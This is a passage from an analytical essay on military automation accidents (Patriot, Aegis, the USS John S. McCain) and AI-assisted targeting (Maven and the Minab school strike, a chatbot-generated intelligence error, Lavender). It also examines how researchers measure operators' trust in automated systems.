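The comparison is also limited because Patriot's main targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The Army preferred automation partly because Patriot had to defend against these missiles.

#### The *Vincennes*

The Navy's emphasis on human judgment did not prevent the Aegis-equipped USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988. The ship fired after its crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and were fighting Iranian boats at the same time.

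Ding explains in more detail how they could have made that mistake. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for an indicator that would show this directly. Managers objected that the screen had little room, operators might get too much information, the radar might not support a reliable calculation, and the Navy hadn't asked for it.

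Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Investigators haven't settled which explanation is right. Under either, the crew could have trusted Aegis completely and still made the error.

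The *Vincennes* incident qualifies Hawley's claim about poorly prepared crews, because the crew introduced an error of its own rather than simply passing on the machine's output.

A more recent case shows that extra operators improve a decision only if they are willing and able to challenge it. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the ship.

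### Does the fault begin with the software contract?

Ding, a political scientist, traces accidents like these to how the military buys software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements at the start, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Its operators have little say until late in the process. Ding argues that this causes accidents because displays may be confusing, developers may not foresee how people will use the system, and known faults may remain because they are too expensive to fix by then.

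He compares this explanation with two established ones. "Normal accidents" theory holds that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are highly complex and leave little time to recover, because small problems combine in unexpected ways. By contrast, research on "high-reliability organizations" finds that some organizations operate dangerous technology safely by learning from failures and deferring to experienced staff on the front line.

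Ding's other naval case is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned unexpectedly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, its commanding officer had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take control of the steering. They became confused about which station controlled each propeller. The system used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and crews the Navy surveyed afterward overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls.

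The commander had become used to the backup mode partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions, but that mode removed built-in safeguards. People who don't trust a system may switch to a more dangerous alternative, especially if the developer hasn't made clear what the alternative leaves out.

Ding contrasts these cases with the airlift from Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit, which works in short cycles and gets frequent feedback from users. The evacuation of more than 120,000 people overloaded the software, but the team made several fixes within 12 hours based on user reports. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a software failure would have had different consequences from those in the other cases. The success is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up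 repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents fatal accidents.

Ding's explanation works best for the *Vincennes* and the *McCain*, where early advice from experienced operators could have led to better displays or controls. It fits Patriot less well, because tests and exercises had already revealed that the software misclassified targets and that the identification system was unreliable, but the Army and its contractors didn't act effectively on those findings. The design may have been too expensive to change by then, as Ding argues, but according to research on high-reliability organizations, an organization that is bad at learning would also be expected to fail in this way. Hawley's account supports both explanations. He criticizes the waterfall method, but also says that officials dismissed human errors in tests as training problems and then never fixed the training.

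Other causes had little to do with how Patriot's software was developed. The Tornado's transponder failed, the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, and planners routed aircraft without enough regard for the batteries below. Ding accepts that normal accidents theory best fits the F/A-18 case, in which several radars tracking the same aircraft may together have produced a false missile track.

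He also thinks more experienced operators probably couldn't have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The RAF board's findings suggest otherwise for the Tornado. A crew that had learned to wait a little longer might have seen the label change, and a crew with a working link to headquarters might have recognized the jet.

Three accidents and one success are too few to show how much the development method matters. Patriot's nine successful interceptions came from the same development process as its two shootdowns. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many systems developed with and without early operator involvement.

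### What eleven engagements can't show

Hawley describes the two shootdowns as 18% of Patriot's engagements. Ding gives a rate of 25%, but he also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot was the target. Hawley's figure is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The rate per engagement is more relevant to an operator about to fire than to a pilot about to take off, for whom the more relevant rate is two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000.

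None of these figures shows how well crews could tell correct labels from incorrect ones. That would require knowing how often they rejected a false threat:

| | Patriot engaged | Patriot did not engage |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile threatening a defended area | 9 | 0 |
| Friendly aircraft or false track labeled as a missile | 2 | Unknown |

The accident reports don't show how often crews or commanders stopped a false missile label from causing an error. The reports would look the same whether the software produced only two false labels during the war and nobody stopped either in time, or it produced 200 and people prevented 99% of the possible errors. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units also held fire against six real missiles because of where the missiles were expected to land. The units therefore didn't shoot at everything,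 but this doesn't show that they could recognize a false label.

The cases also do not show how much of the risk comes from automation, because people misidentify friendly forces when using other weapons too. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

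Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the director, unlike the board, didn't know what the missile would hit. Hawley had himself described the dangers of automated air defense in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootdowns, and says one of the Army's investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened. But he says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

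Secrecy makes these explanations harder to check. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board had access to classified briefings but said there was often too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

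## Reports from current wars: AI-assisted targeting

By 2004 the public could read a British board's findings on the Tornado shootdown, but newer targeting software has no comparable public record. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists who often rely on unnamed officials. The software helps people decide what to attack but, unlike Patriot, doesn't fire anything, so a commander may be trusting an analyst who trusted the software.

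### From sensor data to a strike

The US military's main program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find targets by running algorithms on drone video and other data. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

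Senior officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. In outline, the work divides like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combining information | Brings drone video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into one display | Collect intelligence and keep target records up to date |
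| Detecting | Picks out possible vehicles, people and other objects in images | Judge whether a detection is right and what it means |
| Recommending | Proposes priority targets | Accept, question or reject them |
| Choosing a weapon | Suggests options | Make the choice |
| Approving | Supplies material for the decision | Authorize the strike |

A person still approves the strike, but by then the software has influenced which sites that person sees and which weapons are suggested for them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

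Each step can fail separately, so no single accuracy figure covers them all. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. These figures may be out of date, and they cover only detection, not whether a building the software locates correctly is the right thing to attack.

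None of the steps tests whether hitting the listed sites will achieve the war's aims, so a commander could have well-founded trust in every target and still be wrong to expect the strikes to win the war. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

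### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and said a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) also lists at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded.

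Other counts are higher. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, and a July letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) mentions a reported toll of at least 175. According to an Associated Press reconstruction on the Airwars website, the number of munitions and the full list of the dead remain unsettled.

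The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which show the school building inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Describing the site as part of the base would have been easy to defend before the wall was built, but that was at least nine years before the strike.

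#### Who fired, and at what

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong, although President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the US had opened a formal investigation. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US was responsible. According to Airwars, by June the US had not admitted causing civilian harm, but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard's base.

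The mission also concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. That finding is compatible with an intelligence error, since officers could have aimed at the building while wrongly believing that it belonged to the Guard. The weapon would then have worked as intended, and any trust in its accuracy would have been justified.

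#### What unnamed officials say about Maven

In September Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, based on people involved in the review and summarized by EconoTimes. According to the account, military records still labeled the school site as a Guard facility, and the site was among those Maven recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The people who normally assess the risk to civilians did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

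The military may also have missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. A further vetting step was optional, and it isn't clear whether anyone carried it out. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both the old target database and its delayed replacement, didn't directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

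An earlier article, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. They said that officials had failed to recognize subtle changes in satellite images, and that analysts had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. In this view, AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

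These accounts are mostly compatible. People could have left an old label in a database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and other people could have relied on that recommendation without checking the evidence. It is harder to establish whether anyone would have looked more carefully without Maven. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." AI that copies the existing process could make the same error faster.

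David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said on October 23 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody has published the inquiry's findings on this point, but Bloomberg's account also describes Maven as informing a human decision, so Petraeus may well be right. However, a person who gives final approval to a site may know nothing about it beyond its label. In March, 120 Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified that the target was accurate, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*.

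The inquiry could answer them. The Pentagon put a general from outside Central Command in charge of it, and he submitted a first draft in April, lawmakers say. Central Command has held the draft since, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on November 3. By November 26 the findings were still secret, so outsiders couldn't check what the unnamed officials had said.

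#### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and about 13,000 in the first month. Each review could have taken longer than 86 seconds, because many people can work at once and analysts had built large target lists before the war. For example, fifty officers each working a 12-hour shift could have spent about 36 minutes on every first-day target. But the actual reviews may have been shorter. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut some of the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and Feldstein calls the time for review "exceedingly small."

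Errors too rare for one officer to notice add up for the commander, as they do with friendly aircraft over an air-defense battery. If 1 target in 1,000 were a civilian building with an outdated military label that nobody caught, an officer who approved 20 targets would have a 2% chance of approving such a building. Over 13,000 strikes, the commander would expect 13 to be on such buildings.

The commander needed to know when someone had last compared the school's label with recent evidence, and whether anyone had looked for civilians there. If Bloomberg's account is right, specialists hadn't checked for civilians. It isn't publicly known whether Maven's display showed the label's age or indicated that this check was missing. If it showed neither, the school would have looked much like a target that analysts had reviewed the week before.

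### Checking software with more software

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Some targeting experts have proposed automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, after which a person would review any anomalies.

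How much this helps depends mainly on where the second program gets its information. If it rereads the database that listed the school as a military site, it will probably reach the same conclusion. It might find the error by checking a public map for a school or satellite images for a new wall.

The following example uses invented figures. Of 1,000 proposed targets, 10 are wrong. People working alone catch half of the errors, software with fresh evidence catches 80%, and software that rereads the old records catches 20%. People and software make their mistakes independently.

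| Check | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 5 | 5 |
| Software with old records only | 2 | 8 |
| Software with fresh evidence only | 8 | 2 |
| People, plus software with fresh evidence | 9 | 1 |

Adding good software to human review is the best option here. Replacing people with good software also helps, but replacing them with software that shares the database's blind spots makes matters worse. A commander told only that "AI now verifies the intelligence" can't tell which of the last three rows applies.

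Even good software would raise many false alarms. If the program with fresh evidence also flagged 5% of the 990 correct targets, reviewers would get about 50 false alarms along with the 8 wrong targets it caught. They could easily check 58 sites in a day, but after a run of false alarms they might start to dismiss the flags. They might also stop looking at the roughly 942 targets without a flag, two of which would still be wrong.

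There is some reason to worry that software is replacing people. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's center for protecting civilians. The center lost most of its employees and gave up a database of records. At the same time, it was building an AI assistant meant to make its work faster. An assistant could help the remaining staff cover more sites, but fewer people would have the experience to notice when it was wrong.

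The public reports on the new checks don't state what share of errors the checks catch. The military could measure this by planting records it knows are false among the real ones, before any strike list depends on the data, and counting how many the software and its reviewers find. Lewis also emphasizes checks after a strike, and told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody goes back to see if the answer was right, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, he said, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. The changes are a good reason to expect fewer errors like the one in Minab, but until the military has results from both kinds of check, commanders have little basis for estimating how many fewer.

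### The Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN's account relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an error that began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to others in the military.

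Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that its conclusion came from a chatbot. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying.

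One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war," though boarding the ship might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. Central Command didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Schuler reports that the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's requests.

Here the commander trusted an analyst who had trusted a chatbot. People in large organizations have to rely on one another like this, since a commander can't redo every analyst's work. This is safe as long as someone in the chain has good grounds for the claim and the others have good grounds for trusting that person. In this case, nobody seems to have checked the chatbot's conclusion against its sources until the operation was under way. Each person who passed the report along made it look better supported without adding evidence.

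The format made this worse because a finished report normally implies that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Commanders learn how far to trust such reports from years of reading them, but software can now produce the same format without that work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it's much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it's based on.

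Suppose that 2% of conventional reports are false, and that 10% are false when an analyst has copied a chatbot's conclusion without checking it. If a quarter of all reports are of the second kind, 4% of the total will be false. A commander who can't tell the two kinds apart can only place 96% confidence in every report, which is slightly too low for the conventional reports and much too high for the others. A line at the top of each report that disclosed any use of AI, and whether anyone had checked its sources, would let the commander adjust that confidence for each kind.

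Before ordering the operation, the commander needed to know whether any source described the cargo or the chatbot had inferred it. This information was available, since the officials who stopped the boarding found it by checking the underlying intelligence. But the report looked normal, so the commander had no particular reason to ask.

CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching AI mistakes. The public can't tell how many false reports people stopped early, or how many they acted on without discovering the error.

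### Israel's Lavender system

Commanders may also know roughly how often a system is wrong and accept that error rate. According to *+972 Magazine*, the Israeli program Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. Keating summarizes the magazine's finding that early in the war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the program's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

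The magazine based its April 2024 report on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had authorized wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. This contradicts the officers' account of what the software was for, but both accounts of the checks may be true, since an army can require a careful examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it.

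If the officers' account is accurate, the routine could remove very few of the errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only that the target is male rejects the 10 women and approves the other 990 people, 90 of whom are not militants. The error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. The officers' trust could be well calibrated on average, because they would know that about one target in ten was a mistake. But it would have almost no resolution, because they couldn't tell which targets were mistakes.

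To improve on the software, they needed evidence about the particular person, such as a recent intercept or a witness, and enough time to weigh it. The commander who set the routine also needed an estimate of how many relatives or neighbors might die in strikes on people the software had identified correctly. The 10% figure doesn't include those deaths because it covers only mistakes about who belonged to an armed group. Better information about Lavender's accuracy wouldn't have provided that estimate, or settled whether an error rate of one in ten was acceptable when each error could kill someone.

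### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. Shabibi tried to find out by studying an earlier campaign, in an analysis for Airwars published in November 2026. The analysis starts from December 2017, when Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. US forces had already been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than ten years, which gave Shabibi an earlier period for comparison.

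Civilian harm increased after Maven arrived. In the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) also finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The timing is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with strikes that didn't. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, which could have led to more civilian deaths even without new software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars of the time.

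It also matters whether Airwars' critics and supporters mean harm per strike or total harm. If the number of strikes doubled and each remained as dangerous, civilian deaths would double even though targeting had become no less accurate. Maven might still have contributed to the increase if finding targets faster made the extra strikes possible. And if Maven assisted only one strike in ten, it could have doubled the harm in those strikes while raising the total by just 10%, which would be hard to detect in patchy casualty data.

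The analysis is more useful as a challenge to the claim that AI has already made war safer for civilians. Supporting that claim would require a campaign in which AI reduced civilian harm, and Somalia isn't one. To decide whether to trust Maven, a commander there would have needed a record of which strikes it had assisted and casualty counts from someone other than the unit that carried out the strikes.

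Shabibi describes one strike in which the software's role is unusually clear. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

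Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A test of how well it finds vehicles would have counted this as a success, and as a case where the software did better than people. But the commander needed to know who was inside and where they were going, which the detection couldn't show. With a raid in progress, a vehicle approaching unseen might have been a serious threat to the troops, and there may have been little time to check. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

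## How trust is measured

Reports that officers trusted Maven or Lavender too much rely on what people told journalists afterward. Testers need evidence they can collect during use and compare between crews. Under the Pentagon's 2024 test manual, testers are supposed to evaluate operators' confidence in a system, but they choose the method. They can ask people about their trust, watch their behavior, or record signals such as gaze and heart rate.

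These methods don't all measure the same thing. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues link most questionnaires to beliefs about whether a system deserves trust, and behavioral measures to the risks people take as a result. They also warn that researchers new to the field often write their own questions without validating them. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust surveys of very uneven quality and recommend combining surveys with other methods.

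A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, treats validity as the more important test. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a crew might give the same answers every week to questions that measure how much they like the manufacturer rather than how much they trust the system.

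### Questionnaires

| Scale | Length and scoring | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale (2000) | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 | "The system is deceptive"; "I am confident in the system" |
| Schaefer's human-robot scale (2016) | 40 items, or 14 in the short form, each from 0 to 100% | What percentage of the time will this robot be "dependable"? "Unresponsive"? |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST (2020) | 9 statements, rated 1 to 7 | "I understand the system's limitations"; "The system performs consistently" |

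#### The Jian scale

Researchers use the Jian scale more than any other trust scale, although there are doubts about how it was developed. Jian, Bisantz and Drury began with words that people associate with trust and used statistics to group them. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalog of measures for human-robot interaction, note that the finished scale consists of statements instead. The developers didn't report how they turned the words into statements, and it isn't clear whether they tested the statements.

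Later research has partly made up for this. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two studies, each with 270 people. Participants read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car, and then filled in the scale. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others about one that did not. Scores were much higher for the better systems and strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. This is good evidence that the scale detects differences in how trustworthy a system seems. But participants only read about the systems, so the studies couldn't show whether the scores predict what people do.

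The same research found that trust and distrust behave as two related factors, whereas Jian and colleagues had treated them as opposite ends of one scale. A single combined score can hide mixed views. For example, an operator might think an air-defense battery's software is excellent in clear conditions but dangerous under jamming, and so give 6 out of 7 to both the trusting and the distrustful statements. Scoring reverses the distrustful answers, turning each 6 into a 2, and the average comes out near 4. An operator with no opinion who chose the midpoint for every statement would get about the same score. Testers can tell the two operators apart if they report the trust and distrust scores separately.

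Twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a task, so the 2025 research also tested a three-question version, which produced similar results. Researchers who shorten or reword the scale themselves can't assume their version will also produce similar results, because altering a validated survey can easily undo its validation (*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, 2025).

#### Schaefer's scale

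On Schaefer's scale, operators estimate what percentage of the time a system will show each of many qualities, such as being "reliable", and the total score is the average of these estimates. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that an operator expects 80% of the software's labels to be correct. Even if the software is right 80% of the time, the matching score doesn't show that the operator's trust is well calibrated.

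Some of the qualities are also a poor fit for weapons. People who fill in the full scale rate how often a robot will be "pleasant" and "friendly," but to an air-defense crew "friendly" means on their own side. The 14-item form avoids some of this, but according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), only 11 of its items can be identified in Schaefer's paper, so a team that works from the paper alone can't be sure it is asking the same questions as everyone else.

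#### TOAST

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire with four statements about how well the respondent understands the system and five about how well the system performs. Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested it on military-affiliated and civilian groups in 2020. In both groups, the answers clustered into understanding and performance, and they predicted scores on related measures.

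Scoring performance and understanding separately is useful because a crew with a high performance score and a low understanding score may need training on how the software fails. However, the scale records only whether people think they understand the system. The Patriot crews of 2003, who misjudged their software, might have strongly agreed that they understood its limitations. A short quiz on those limitations would have been a better test of their understanding.

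### Do the scores predict what people do?

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (2022), Porter and Fealing tested TOAST in an online experiment for IDA. They asked 294 people to sort bullets from empty casings, by hand or with a program called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the other half.

Participants first decided item by item whether to use Helper. TOAST scores fell among those with the worse version and barely changed among those with the better one. Participants then had to decide for four items at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. Scores fell in both groups, even though Helper was as accurate as before. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each item.

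As the penalty rose, the share of people who sorted by hand increased from 56% to about two-thirds. TOAST scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much a person's choices changed in response. This doesn't rule out a link between trust and how much people used Helper overall, because someone who nearly always used Helper and someone who hardly ever did could both have ignored the penalty. Participants were also playing for bonuses of only 50 cents.

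*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) examined pilots' overall use of automation. Seventeen US Army aviators managed four tasks at once on a computer, including tracking a target and handling communications. Automation could take over any of the tasks, and the aviators filled in the Jian scale after each of four trials.

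The aviators' scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they started it themselves or whether they accepted a prompt to use it. The type of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators turned automation on unprompted more often for tracking and managing resources, and accepted more prompts when they were busy. They used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, though the five-minute trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference.

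Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust scores and use. Even so, testers shouldn't assume that a crew's scores predict whether it will rely on a system or check it.

### Ratings during a task

A questionnaire at the end of a mission gives one score for a period in which trust may have risen and fallen several times. Asking about trust during the mission could show those changes, and it lets researchers compare each answer with what the person does next.

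*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the training and simulation company CAE. Twenty-eight people, five of whom had experience with drones, supervised simulated drones after an imaginary tornado in Houston. They had to find survivors and deliver supplies in four 12-minute missions, with either four or eight drones. Software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes its advice switched between good and poor without warning. Some of the poor routes led through smoke that could damage the drones.

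Participants rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 5, pressing one key to raise the rating, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged. A prompt reminded them to rate again 30 seconds after each rating. They could read a recommendation before deciding, or accept or reject it unread. Hartzler and colleagues inferred high trust when participants accepted a recommendation unread, moderately low trust when they read it first, and very low trust when they rejected it unread.

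Participants' ratings were related to their behavior, and they accepted more sets of recommendations unread when they had recently reported high trust. But the evidence is fairly thin. Participants read 81% of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted only 23 unread. The statistical test also overstates the certainty of the link, because it treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent. The ratings had no clear relationship with how well people did on the missions.

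Participants apparently had time to check the advice, and checking is sensible when it takes little effort, so reading the advice may not have indicated low trust. Hartzler and colleagues think a higher workload would have made the choice more revealing, although people who are too busy may accept advice they don't trust.

The order of the advice also mattered. Participants who received poor advice at the start of a mission rejected more of the good advice later. A tester who happened to begin with the hardest cases could therefore conclude that a crew was too suspicious.

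Participants often ignored the on-screen prompt until a researcher told them to respond. That might be tolerable in a laboratory but not in an air-defense battery under attack. Asking only one question at least keeps the interruption short. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) found that when something had clearly damaged trust, a single question detected the change about as well as two longer questionnaires. A single question may be less useful for explaining why trust changed.

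### Bodily signals

Researchers have looked for signs of trust in eye movements, pupil size, heart rate, sweating and brain activity, which sensors can record without interrupting anyone. An operator who keeps looking back at the raw radar data, for example, may doubt the software's label.

The bodily signals used to measure trust also change for other reasons. Ranes and colleagues say that the bodily measures suitable for flight medicine track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust, so they left those measures out of their analysis. Hartzler and colleagues recorded gaze, pupil size and heart rate but did not report the results. Their eye tracker came with software that converts pupil changes into a workload score.

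Heart rate and gaze are ambiguous measures of trust. If an air-defense operator's heart rate jumps when a "hostile" label appears, the operator may distrust the label, or may believe it and be afraid. An operator might check the radar data several times for each of two aircraft on the screen but have no time to check any of them when there are twelve, and the lack of checking would look like trust.

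Researchers can try to separate the effects of trust and workload by changing the software's reliability while keeping workload constant, and then doing the reverse. The separation can't be complete, because trust affects workload. Ranes and colleagues cite research in which people reported more workload as they lost trust in unreliable automation. Distrust may therefore raise a signal indirectly, by increasing workload.

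Cost is another obstacle to using bodily signals to measure trust, and some sensors get in the way of the work. For now, these signals may be most useful for finding moments to ask operators about. If an operator's pulse and gaze change sharply during an exercise, a tester can replay that moment and ask what the operator was thinking.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Behavior is more directly relevant to safety than a score or a heartbeat, but testers have to count the right things. Suppose that a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. An operator's decision is correct if the operator accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Three operators respond as follows:

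| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Share of all advice accepted | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance: share of wrong advice accepted | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Under-reliance: share of right advice rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 84 | 68 |

Operators B and C both accept 80% of the advice, which matches the system's reliability, but only B has any resolution. C accepts 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, as someone picking 80 cases at random would on average. A tester who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would call B and C equally well calibrated.

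C also makes 12 more mistakes than A, who never questions anything. A commander who told A to be more skeptical, without giving A a way to tell good advice from bad, might make A behave like C.

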